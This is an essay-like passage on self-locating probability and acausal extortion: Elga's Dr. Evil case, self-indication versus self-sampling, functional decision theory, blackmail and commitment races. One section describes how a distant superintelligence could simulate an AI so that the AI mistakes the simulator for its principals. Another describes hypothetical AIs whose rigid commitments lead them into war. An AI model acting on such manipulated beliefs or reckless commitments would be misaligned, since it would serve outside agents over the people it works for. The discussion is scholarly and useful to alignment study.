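In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. They make the copy whichever way it lands, so the toss has no bearing on who he is. If he should think here that he is equally likely to be Al or the copy, he should think the same in Duplication.

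In Coma, the researchers toss the coin and make the copy, but let only one of the two wake and keep the other in a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the copy wakes if it lands tails.

Elga makes three claims about what Al's credence in heads should be when he wakes in Toss and Duplication:

- It should be 10 percent.
- It should still be 10 percent on the supposition that he is Al.
- It should still be 10 percent on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the copy.

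These claims fix the probability of all four possibilities. Let a be his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al, b that it landed tails and he is Al, and d that it landed tails and he is the copy. Given that he is Al, his credence in heads is a / (a + b). Given the supposition in the last claim, it is a / (a + d). Both equal 10 percent, so b and d must be equal. Together they make up the 90 percent that he gives to tails, so each is 45 percent. Since a / (a + b) is 10 percent, a must be 5 percent. That leaves 5 percent for the possibility that the coin landed heads and he is the copy.

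| | He is Al | He is the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 50 percent, as Indifference requires.

Only the last claim is controversial, and Elga uses Coma to support it. Whoever wakes in Coma knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the copy. Al went to sleep knowing that heads had a 10 percent chance. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the toss since then, so his credence in heads should still be 10 percent.

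Waking with memories of being Al is no evidence about how the coin landed, because Al knew all along that somebody would wake with those memories on either result. Someone might object that he should trust his memory of being Al, which would mean that the coin landed heads. But then whoever woke up should conclude that it landed heads, even if it landed tails.

### Whether the argument is circular

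Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Al does learn something relevant. When he wakes in Coma, he is no longer sure who he is, and he knows the answer depends entirely on the coin. Any reason to think he is Al is therefore a reason to think the coin landed heads.

Let p be Al's credence in Toss and Duplication that he is Al, and let P₀ be the chance of heads. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, his credence in heads when he wakes in Coma should be F × P₀, where

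F = p / (P₀ × p + (1 − P₀) × (1 − p))

If p is 1/2, F is 1 and Al's credence in heads stays at 10 percent. If p is 0.9, F is 5 and his credence rises to 50 percent. F equals 1 only when p is 1/2, so Elga's claim about Coma holds only for someone who already thinks he is equally likely to be Al or the copy. When Azhar and colleagues repeat Elga's derivation with F included, Al ends up with the same value of p he started with.

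Elga replied to his critics by email that the argument need not be circular. Someone can accept the claim about Coma as a premise without further defence, as long as it appeals to them for reasons other than Indifference. The claim appeals to Elga in this way but not to his critics, and both sides accept that reasonable people may disagree about it. *Against Self-Location* (2024) questions a different step, the inference from what Al should think in Toss and Duplication, on a certain supposition, to what he should think in Coma. It recommends caution about drawing serious scientific conclusions from Indifference.

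This dispute makes little difference to what Dr. Evil should do. Azhar and colleagues think equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no evidence either way, and they agree that he should surrender. Even with only a 1 percent credence that he is Dup, he should surrender if torture is more than a hundred times as bad as surrendering.

### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) doubts that Dr. Evil should have any exact credence about who he is. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots a probability of 1/37, but nobody has a comparable reason to give an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, Weatherson calls the result of the spin risky and the attack uncertain. He thinks that justifying an exact probability requires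 evidence, and that Indifference derives one from a lack of evidence.

He represents an uncertain belief by a range of probabilities. Al might assign the range 0.2 to 0.8 to being Al, and the same range to being the copy. This treats the two possibilities alike without assigning either a probability of 1/2.

Weatherson answers the argument from Coma with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first, her credence that the die landed on 2 is 1/6. Then she hears that Mack's horse won, which means that the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won. She has no exact credence about horse 2, so she no longer has one about the die. In the same way, Al's credence about the coin becomes inexact once he knows that how it landed depends on who he is. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence from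 10 percent, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it there.

Indifference also creates a problem when there are infinitely many copies. Suppose Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many copies of her and has given her and each copy a serial number that she cannot see. Under Indifference, she should give every number the same credence. Any credence above zero would make the total infinite, so each must be zero. But then the total is also zero, although she is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, the standard rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. Weatherson finds the rule more plausible than Indifference, but a few theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, would rather give up the rule. In another of his cases, Weatherson shows that a similar problem arises when infinitely many copies are merely possible, even if that possibility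 has a probability of zero.

One can also deny that Dr. Evil and Dup have the same evidence. Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence is what she knows. On that view, the original may know that he is Dr. Evil, while Dup only falsely believes it. Elga has to reject this view, and Weatherson notes that its supporters will not accept Indifference.

Dr. Evil can still have reason to surrender even if his credence that he is Dup is inexact. If it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and torture is a hundred times as bad as surrendering, surrendering is better at every point in the range. If it ranges from 0 to 1, surrendering is better at some points and worse at others, so he needs another rule to decide.

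### What the case leaves out

The Philosophy Defense Force has written to Dr. Evil, so he knows that it exists and what it wants. It also always keeps its word. An acausal extorter, by contrast, is merely possible, and Indifference does not cover merely possible copies.

The principle applies only to people within a single possible world. Elga rejects a stronger principle that would give equal credence to every situation that feels the same, whichever possible world it belongs to. Under that principle, if some possible world contains a lone brain in a vat whose experiences match a person's own, she would have to think herself as likely to be that brain as to be living the life she seems to be living. Elga calls this absurd and thinks it reasonable to give such a hypothesis very little credence, even if no evidence rules it out.

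That freedom disappears when someone is already confident that the copies exist. Elga borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all receiving the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he thinks many of them are in exactly his state, he should be confident that he is one of them.

The target's credence that she is a copy therefore depends on the probability that her world contains an extorter running copies and the probability that she is a copy if it does. Indifference gives only the second probability, which is N/(N + 1) when there are N copies and one original.

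Dup also exists whatever Dr. Evil decides, whereas the alien in the earlier scenario runs copies only if it expects the target to refuse. If the alien's predictions are reliable, a target who is about to comply can infer that there are no copies. Her credence that she is a copy then depends partly on the choice she is still making.

### Whether the number of copies is evidence

Suppose the target considers just two possible worlds. One contains an extorter and N = 10¹² copies of the target, and has a prior probability of q = 10⁻⁹. The other contains only the original. If the extorter's world is the actual one, she is almost certainly a copy. This doesn't settle whether the number of copies also makes that world more likely to be actual.

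Philosophers have two main rules for weighing worlds with different numbers of observers, both named by Nick Bostrom. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) defines the self-sampling assumption as the rule that a person should reason as if she were chosen at random from all the observers in a suitable reference class. If that class contains only observers in exactly her state, having more of them does not make a world more probable. Under the self-indication assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from all possible observers. The wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that each possible observer counts in proportion to the probability that it exists.

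To apply self-indication, the target multiplies each world's prior by the number of observers in her state and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Before rescaling, the extorter's world has a weight of q × (N + 1), and the other world has a weight of 1 − q. The total is 1 + qN, of which the copies account for qN.

| | Credence that she is a copy | With q = 10⁻⁹ and N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | q × N/(N + 1) | about 10⁻⁹ |
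| Self-indication | qN/(1 + qN) | about 0.999 |

Under self-sampling, complying is worthwhile only if the harm is about a billion times as bad as complying, so the comparison with Pascal's wager holds. Under self-indication, a harm only slightly worse than complying is enough, provided that the extorter would certainly harm her copies if they refused and spare them if they complied. A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't help her in that case, because the probability is not tiny under self-indication.

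The two rules also give different results when the extorter runs more copies. If N rises to 10²⁴, the self-sampling figure hardly changes, because it cannot exceed q, while the self-indication figure rises to within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Under self-indication, someone can make an extorter more probable just by naming more copies, unless the prior falls at least as fast as the number rises. Pascal's mugger similarly made his offer tempting by naming a larger reward.

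Self-sampling protects the target only if q is small. Cosmologists face a similar problem with Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance with the apparent memories of ordinary people. *Bracketing and Boltzmann brains* (2024) describes an argument that if a large universe would contain overwhelmingly many Boltzmann brains, a person should be about as confident that she is one as she is that the universe is that large. That confidence would be substantial, because there is ordinary scientific evidence for a large universe.

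### The case for self-indication

Supporters of self-indication treat a person's own existence as ordinary evidence. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* argues that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist, so learning that she exists should make her think it more likely that the world has many people.

Proponents of this view find further support in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Elga holds that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, while the philosopher David Lewis held that it should be 1/2. Indifference alone does not decide between these answers. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that it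 justifies equal credence in the two tails wakings, but not in all three, because the heads waking belongs to a different possible world.

The argument for 1/3 starts from a modified experiment in which the researchers wake Sleeping Beauty on both days, whichever way the coin lands. There are then four possible wakings, and she should give each a credence of 1/4. If they now tell her that this is not the Tuesday waking after heads, three equally probable wakings remain, and only one of them follows heads. She then seems to know exactly what she would know on waking in the original experiment, so her credence in heads should be 1/3 there too.

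A similar argument applies to the target. Suppose that in the world without the extorter, a harmless researcher runs 10¹² copies of her. The two worlds now contain equally many observers in her state, so her credence in the extorter's world stays at 10⁻⁹. The researcher then tells all the copies that they are copies, and the target hears nothing. Almost every observer in her state in the researcher's world would have been told, so the silence is strong evidence for the extorter's world, and her credence in it rises to 0.999. Supporters of self-indication ask why it should matter whether the researcher's copies existed for a moment and then learned what they were, or never existed.

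*Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (Meacham 2008) offers a rule that blocks both arguments. Under this rule, a person's credence in a possible world changes only when her evidence rules out whole worlds. If she learns that she is not a particular person in some world, she only redistributes that world's credence among the people in it she might still be. So the woman's credence in heads stays at 1/2, and the target's credence in the extorter's world stays at 10⁻⁹.

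Meacham also argues that counting observers as Elga does leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose a woman gives some tiny credence to the hypothesis that somebody is constantly building brains in vats in exactly her state. If a larger number of such brains makes the hypothesis more probable, her credence will keep growing toward certainty, even though she has seen no sign of any vat. The hypothesis that an extorter is running copies is of the same type.

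Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Suppose physicists have two equally well-supported theories, and one implies a trillion times as many people in our situation as the other. Under self-indication, a philosopher could be almost certain that the more populous theory is true before anyone ran an experiment. Some supporters of self-indication accept this conclusion because it follows from the arguments for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, and because they find the alternatives worse.

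Infinite worlds are a problem even for those who accept self-indication. If a person gives any credence to worlds with infinitely many observers like her, self-indication makes her practically certain that she lives in one. But *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) notes, in discussing Boltzmann brains, that if there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many deceived ones, she may be unable to conclude which kind she is. The formula that gave 0.999 no longer applies if there are infinitely many originals and infinitely many copies.

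### The case for self-sampling and its reference class

Neal describes a problem that seems to force people to accept self-sampling. In a large enough universe, some freak observer will see any given experimental result by chance, so the fact that somebody saw it is no evidence for any theory. The result becomes evidence again if each observer treats herself as a random member of a larger group, because most observers see what the true theory predicts.

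But this works only if the reference class includes people with other experiences, and including them changes the calculation about the extorter. Suppose each of the target's two worlds also contains ten billion ordinary people, and she includes them in her class. About 99 percent of all observers in the extorter's world then have exactly her experience, compared with about one in ten billion in the other world. Her experience is therefore about ten billion times as probable in the extorter's world, and her credence that she is a copy rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 0.9.

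She can keep the low figure by counting only people in exactly her state or by following Meacham's rule, but both choices make her ignore what looks like good evidence. Suppose ten people wake in identical rooms, knowing nothing about themselves except that a fair coin decided whether one of them or all ten would get a red jacket. A woman who finds herself in a red jacket should surely suspect that all ten have one. Under either rule, her credence that they do stays at 1/2, because somebody would have a red jacket however the coin landed.

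She could use a wide reference class for jackets and a narrow one for extorters, but she would need a reason to treat them differently. Without one, she would struggle to combine ordinary learning from evidence with complete indifference to how many copies a hypothesis describes. The most direct remaining way to keep the threat improbable is to lower q itself, so that a world with more copies has a smaller prior.

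### Rival extorters with copies

Even if self-indication is right, the figure of 0.999 depends on considering only one extorter. Suppose the target also considers a rival that has the same prior and would run the same number of copies, but would punish compliance. She also considers harmless simulators, with a prior of one in a million, that would run equally many copies for other reasons. The numbers are illustrative.

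| Possible world | Prior | Copies | Prior × copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter that punishes refusal | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹² | 1,000 |
| Extorter that punishes compliance | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹² | 1,000 |
| Harmless simulators | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 1,000,000 |

A world with no copies has a weight of about 1 on this scale, so she is almost certainly a copy. But her credence that she belongs to the extorter that punishes refusal is only about 0.001. She has the same credence that she belongs to its rival, so she gains nothing by complying.

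The many-gods objection therefore still applies, with each extorter now weighted by the number of copies it runs as well as its prior probability, but any imbalance between extorters matters much more. In the previous section's example, the extorter that punished refusal was 10 percent more probable than its rival, and complying reduced the probability of harm by only 10⁻¹³. If both run the same enormous number of copies and nobody else runs any, her credences that she is a copy run by the first or by the second are close to 11/21 and 10/21, respectively. Complying then reduces the probability of harm by about 1/21, so a harm a little over 21 times as bad as complying is enough to make complying the better choice.

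Elga saw that Dr. Evil could also have used copies against the Philosophy Defense Force. He could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in exactly his state and each facing torture if it surrendered. After reading the message, he would probably be one of those brains, so he should not surrender. The Force could have answered with thousands of brains of its own, and he could have answered with millions. Elga admitted that he was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a race. The target of an acausal threat is worse off than Dr. Evil because she cannot find out who is making copies or how many each side has.

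### Changing what an AI takes to be its environment

Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, applies this reasoning to machines in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. A distant superintelligence could simulate an AI so many times that the AI's best explanation of its input would be that it was in one of the simulations. The superintelligence could then use the AI's beliefs about its surroundings to influence its behaviour. For example, if the AI's goals refer to whoever is causing its input, it might mistake the simulator for the people it is supposed to serve. The page credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with identifying the problem as a security issue, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion.

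This influence doesn't require a threat of harm, but the AI has to reason about the causes of what it observes. It also has to think that distant superintelligences probably exist, care about what happens in its region, and choose as though their decisions and its model of them were linked. And its goals have to be the kind that can be redirected by changing its beliefs about its surroundings. Because the influence works entirely through the AI's model of distant agents, the page recommends that developers try to keep most AIs from thinking about such agents. A commenter replies that this seems futile for a sophisticated AI if humans can already imagine these scenarios.

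Another comment criticizes the assumption that an AI should give equal credence to being each observer in its position, calling this a failure to learn. According to the comment, an AI that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should conclude that it is not in one. The answer in the comments is that the simulations may really exist, in which case the AI would be correct to believe that it is probably in one, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would leave that belief in place. The failed predictions are also evidence only against simulations that would have become apparent by then. A simulation that behaved exactly like the real world until a single important decision would have given the AI no errors to learn from.

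Arbital adds that the superintelligence would prefer the AI to expect the simulations without its actually running them, much as an extorter would rather bluff, and that it would run them only if it expected to gain more than the resources they used.

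## The view that a policy of refusal removes the threat

An extorter gains nothing by threatening someone who always refuses, so some people reject the comparison with Pascal's wager. Unlike God's existence, the threat depends on what the extorter predicts the target will do.

### Why the size of the harm might not matter

In the wager, a large enough payoff can make up for any low probability because that probability is fixed. Suppose instead that an extorter exists with probability q and makes a threat only if it predicts that the threat will work. Let e be the probability that it harms a target who refuses. With h for the harm and c for the cost of complying, her expected losses are:

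Policy of complying: c

Policy of refusing: q × e × h

A complier loses c whether or not the extorter exists, because she never receives a message that would let her find out. If the extorter predicts perfectly, it never threatens a refuser, so e is zero and a refuser loses nothing. This is true whether the harm is 10 units or 10¹⁵, and whether q is one in a billion or 1. To justify refusing, the target doesn't have to find an equally probable rival extorter, assume a limit on how bad a harm can be, or ignore small probabilities.

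The same reasoning applies to the earlier scenario, in which an alien plans to run copies of the target if she refuses. The alien would adopt this plan only if it predicted that she would comply, and if she complies, it never runs the copies. Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, makes the general point in a footnote to *Research priorities for preventing threats*. An extorter that predicts perfectly either foresees compliance and has nobody to punish, or foresees refusal and makes no threat. It runs no suffering copies in either case, so the target cannot be one.

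### Refusing a god who exists

Stuart Armstrong applies this reasoning to the original wager in a short note, *Extortion and Pascal's wager*. He thinks the threat of hell looks like ordinary extortion, although people normally present it as an abstract fact about how a god, if there is one, happens to have arranged the afterlife. He supposes that the god follows timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and concludes that people should ignore a god who threatens hell, even if they assume he exists, but respond to one who offers heaven.

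The many-gods objection depends on how probable each god is, but Armstrong's argument would still apply if a person were certain that exactly one god existed and was threatening her. The argument is about what sort of person a god has a reason to threaten. A god has a reason to make good offers to people who accept them and to threaten people who give in to threats.

Readers objected in the comments that the abstract-fact interpretation is more reasonable, and that many modern Christians prefer it. If suffering simply follows from unbelief, as injury follows from a fall, nobody is trying to change anyone's behaviour, and a policy of refusal does nothing to prevent the suffering. One reader added that nearly every revealed religion holds that God is good, so an extorting god is not the god those religions describe. Armstrong's argument may therefore not apply to the God Pascal had in mind.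 It applies better to acausal threats, because Roko's superintelligence and the alien both threaten harm to get something.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case of this kind, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it, and it will publish the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the target perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that he will pay. The target then receives a letter telling him that the program is running.

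Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because the program is already running and they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, which is why she blackmails them. Either theorist would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

A functional decision theorist would refuse to pay even if he had received the letter. He compares what would follow from each output of his decision procedure. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and he loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she foresees that and leaves him alone. Because he reasons this way, he never receives the letter.

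Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose there is a 0.09 percent chance that she mistakes a refuser for a payer. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 cost of paying. The functional theorist therefore refuses, even when he knows that she has mistaken him for a payer. But if her error rate rises above 0.1 percent, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and he should pay under the same theory.

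Functional decision theory therefore doesn't support the view that refusal is the better policy however great the harm. In the acausal case, refusal is better only if q × e × h is less than c, which is the inequality from the first section with e as the dependence. A defender of refusal has to show that e is close to zero, but a critic who treats the threat as a Pascal's mugging can accept that e is close to 1. If the extorter certainly exists (q = 1) and the harm is 10¹⁵ times as bad as complying (h = 10¹⁵ × c), e has to be below one in 10¹⁵.

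Another of their cases shows that someone who acts on correlation alone can pay for nothing. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does sends her a letter if and only if the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. An evidential theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. A functional theorist keeps her money, because the presence of termites does not depend on whether she pays or on any prediction of her.

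The evidential theorist gives in to mechanical blackmail because she has already learned from the letter that the program is running. The target of an acausal threat receives no letter, so her refusal can still be evidence that no one is threatening her. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann therefore groups the evidential theory with timeless decision theory for acausal threats. Both favour refusing if refusal lowers the probability of a threat by enough.

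### When extortion pays

How low that probability falls depends on whether extortion is profitable. In Baumann's example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
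| No threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice stands to gain twice as much as she risks. Paying costs Bob $1,000, and refusing would cost him $9,000 more than that. The button hurts him 20 times as much as it hurts her. As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the extorter stands to gain more than it risks, the target would lose less by paying than the extra amount he would lose by refusing, and the threat hurts the target more than the extorter. An extorter that threatens a vast harm easily meets the last two conditions, so the main obstacle is the first.

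Suppose Alice makes the same threat to many people like Bob and always presses the button whenever someone refuses. If a share f of them pay, she makes an average of f × $1,000 − (1 − f) × $500 per person. She profits only if more than one third pay.

An acausal extorter also has to find its targets and simulate them. Let G be what it gains from each target who complies, C the cost of punishing one who refuses, and S the cost of finding and simulating each target. Extortion pays only if

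f × G > (1 − f) × C + S

or, rearranged,

f > (C + S) / (G + C)

| | G | C | S | Share that must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's threat | $1,000 | $500 | $0 | more than 33% |
| Finding each target costs $400 | $1,000 | $500 | $400 | more than 60% |
| Targets retaliate | $1,000 | $2,500 | $0 | more than 71% |
| Finding each target costs $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | no share is enough |
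| Punishing costs almost nothing | $1,000 | $1 | $0 | more than 0.1% |

The row on retaliation uses another of Baumann's examples, in which Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in return, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500. The target of an acausal threat cannot retaliate this way because she cannot reach the extorter.

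Pascal's mugger could raise the stakes by naming a larger number, but an extorter that carries out its threats needs more computing power to inflict a larger harm, because it must run more copies. Its gain does not grow in proportion, because the target can give only a limited amount. If the resources used to punish one refuser are worth a thousand times what the extorter gains from one complier, it gains overall only if more than 99.9 percent of targets comply. Baumann likewise expects that an extorter free to choose the size of its threat would not necessarily choose an enormous one. This limit does not apply to an extorter that predicts well enough never to have to punish anyone, but such an extorter leaves refusers alone.

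### Refusing when it is too late to prevent the threat

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to her again. He thinks it is obvious that she should pay. Even if people who refuse seldom receive such threats, he argues, she has already received one, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option for her.

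The philosopher William MacAskill gives a stronger version of the objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb there. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take Left, even though the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

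Abram Demski, who works on the updateless version of the theory, replies in the comments that agents should judge policies by the probabilities that held before they saw anything. The story describes how the predictor decides where to put the bomb, which implies that things could have gone differently. Agents whose policy is to take Left nearly always find both boxes empty and save $100, and only one in a trillion trillion meets the bomb. Someone choosing a policy beforehand would accept that risk unless death were more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Schwarz admits neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

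MacAskill proposes a compromise in which decision theorists assess acts and dispositions separately. Paying a blackmailer can then be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who refuses. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) similarly suggests treating the forum's theories as accounts of which commitments to make, rather than as rivals to causal and evidential theory. Schwarz would instead change what the agent wants. A causal theorist with enough pride would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than pay, and blackmailers would learn to avoid him.

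These proposals suit ordinary blackmail, where the blackmailer can find out about a person's character. A causal theorist cannot count them as protection from a distant extorter, because changing her character now has no effect on it. Pride also has to outweigh the threatened harm, which is far harder when the harm is the suffering of a trillion copies than when it is a scandal.

But the objection is much weaker when no threat has arrived. Schwarz's victim knows that someone is blackmailing her, and MacAskill's agent can see the bomb. The target of an acausal threat knows neither that the extorter exists nor that it has threatened her, so it is still possible that she is not threatened. Even someone who would pay after receiving a blackmail letter can refuse before one comes without being inconsistent.

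The exception is again a target who may be a copy. If the extorter runs copies to punish refusers, a copy who refuses will suffer for it, and she is in much the same position as someone holding the letter. But an extorter may also run a copy to predict what the target would do. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) reports that many functional theorists make this point about Newcomb's problem, where the agent might be the predictor's simulation. If the target is such a simulation, her refusal causes the extorter to drop the threat, so even a causal theorist who cares about the original has a reason to refuse. The case for complying is stronger if far more copies exist for punishment than for prediction, but that requires an extorter that punishes people whose refusal it could have foreseen.

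### When a few targets comply

Few people can be certain they will keep to a policy of refusal, and a small chance of compliance may be enough to make extortion worthwhile. If an extorter gains 1,000 units from each target who complies, loses 1 unit by punishing each one who refuses, and uses no resources searching for targets, it comes out ahead even when only 1 percent comply. For every 100 targets, it gains 1,000 units from one and loses 99 punishing the rest, a net gain of 901. The same calculation applies to a single person who has a 1 percent chance of giving in.

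In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann wrote that all the major Western powers had signed a commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but that only the United States and Britain kept to it. Kidnappers could therefore still expect some governments to pay. A public promise does give a government a further reason to refuse, because breaking it is embarrassing.

One reply is that a net gain of 901 units from 100 targets is small. If finding and simulating each person takes more than about 9 units, less than 1 percent of what a complier is worth, the extorter makes no net gain. Nobody knows how much the search would take, but an extorter that has to pick out and simulate particular people among all the minds it can imagine may well need more than that.

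Prediction also gives refusers and payers different chances of being threatened. Suppose that 1 percent of people would pay Alice, that she can tell payers from refusers 99 percent of the time, and that she threatens only those she thinks would pay. Among 10,000 people, there are 100 payers and 9,900 refusers. She threatens 99 of the payers, but also 99 refusers whom she has misjudged.

| | Chance of a threat | Average loss |
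|---|---|---|
| Payer | 99% | $990 |
| Refuser | 1% | $100 |

Alice makes $99,000 from those who pay and spends $49,500 on punishing the others, so extortion is profitable if examining each person costs her less than $4.95. With good prediction, extortion can be profitable with far fewer payers than the one third she needed before. Refusing is still better for Bob than paying, by $890 on average. If the button could do him $10 million worth of harm, refusing would cost him $100,000 on average and he would do better to pay.

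Refusing also protects others, because it lowers f. Baumann compares measures against extortion to a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if extortion becomes unprofitable but each would rather someone else bore the burden. A functional decision theorist has another reason to refuse, since her choice is also the choice of everyone who reasons sufficiently like her.

### Extorters that punish refusers anyway

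If an extorter threatens only targets who are likely to comply, a target who understands this can infer that refusing is safe, because the extorter would not have chosen her if she were going to refuse. A commenter on *Research priorities for preventing threats* says an extorter could avoid this problem by committing to make and carry out its threat without first reading the target's source code. Whether she would refuse would then have no effect on whether it threatens her.

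Even a few such extorters matter if the harm is large. Suppose the target's credence that some extorter exists is one in a billion, and that one extorter in a million punishes every refuser while the rest spare them all, so e is one in a million. Complying then has the lower expected loss only if the harm is more than 10¹⁵ times as bad as complying. Without the policy argument, the threshold would be 10⁹, so the argument weakens the threat by a factor of a million.

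Defenders of refusal can answer that an extorter that makes threats without predicting its targets' responses has to punish every refuser it meets, so it gains only if enough of its targets comply. In a population of refusers, it would lose resources on every threat. As the same commenter notes, the target can also copy the extorter's method by committing to refuse without first working out what the extorter has done.

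Some agents might punish refusers out of spite, or because they think refusers deserve it. Schwarz raises the possibility of someone who punishes people just for following functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory is safe from such treatment. They claim that theirs succeeds only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the case at hand and not on how she decides. MacAskill replies that they have not managed to define this class of problems.

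A policy of refusal gives no protection from an agent that punishes for its own satisfaction. The many-gods objection still applies to this threat, because such an agent could just as well punish people who comply. The argument that shared goals break this symmetry applies only to agents that punish to get what they want, and these agents have a reason to spare anyone who will predictably refuse. Together, the two replies cover most possible extorters, but not one that wants something and committed itself to punishing before it made any prediction.

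### Racing to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes why agents might make such commitments. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will give in to any credible threat. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

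An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning, through its own reasoning, what the other agent has done. This forces the other agent to adapt. Because the order depends on each agent's reasoning and not on clock time, two agents can race to commit even if they live a billion years apart. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit first, because agents who can inspect one another's reasoning cannot bluff.

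An agent that commits early does so before thinking things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. Their definitions of a fair bargain differ slightly, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and when they meet, their commitments lock them into war.

For the same reason, a target's commitment to refuse does not guarantee that the extorter will back down. Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The target might refuse, and the extorter, foreseeing this, might make no threat. Baumann finds it just as plausible that the extorter verifiably commits to punishing and the target, foreseeing that, gives in. He sees no obvious solution.

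Baumann mentions an argument that when only one of two agents can predict the other, the one that cannot predict has the advantage, because the predictor will see the other's commitments and have to adapt to them. By this argument, a human whom a superintelligence can simulate perfectly, and who has no idea what it has resolved to do, would move first. She would have to be truly committed, however, which is difficult for a human.

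Another response is to make early commitments unprofitable. Suppose two people have $10 to divide and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. The other demands $6 and is committed to leaving them both with nothing if she doesn't get it. He can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. Her demand then brings her slightly less on average than the $5 she could have had by asking for half. In pure extortion the fair payment is zero, so under the same rule the target never pays.

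The rule removes the incentive to make excessive demands only for agents that expect to meet people who follow it. An agent that committed itself earlier, expecting to meet people who give in, will carry out its punishment even though it now gains nothing. The commitment may have looked worthwhile when the agent made it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents could resist this sort of pressure by not simulating each other until they had committed themselves. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. These races leave e uncertain, so a target who relies on refusal cannot assume that it is zero.

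### Telling a threat from an offer

A target can use a policy of refusing threats and accepting offers only if it can tell them apart. Armstrong's note assumes this is possible, but when a commenter asked how work on distinguishing them was going, the reply was that it had made no progress.

Baumann points out that the payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from trade. Alice and Bob could describe his $1,000 as payment for a service, her not pressing the button, and both are better off if he pays than if she presses it. Calling it extortion requires comparing the outcome with a default. Baumann suggests that the default might be what an agent would do if it were just pursuing its own goals. By that standard, a law that punishes bystanders for not helping in an emergency is technically extortion of anyone who wouldn't otherwise help, even though most people are better off with the law and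 don't regard it as extortion.

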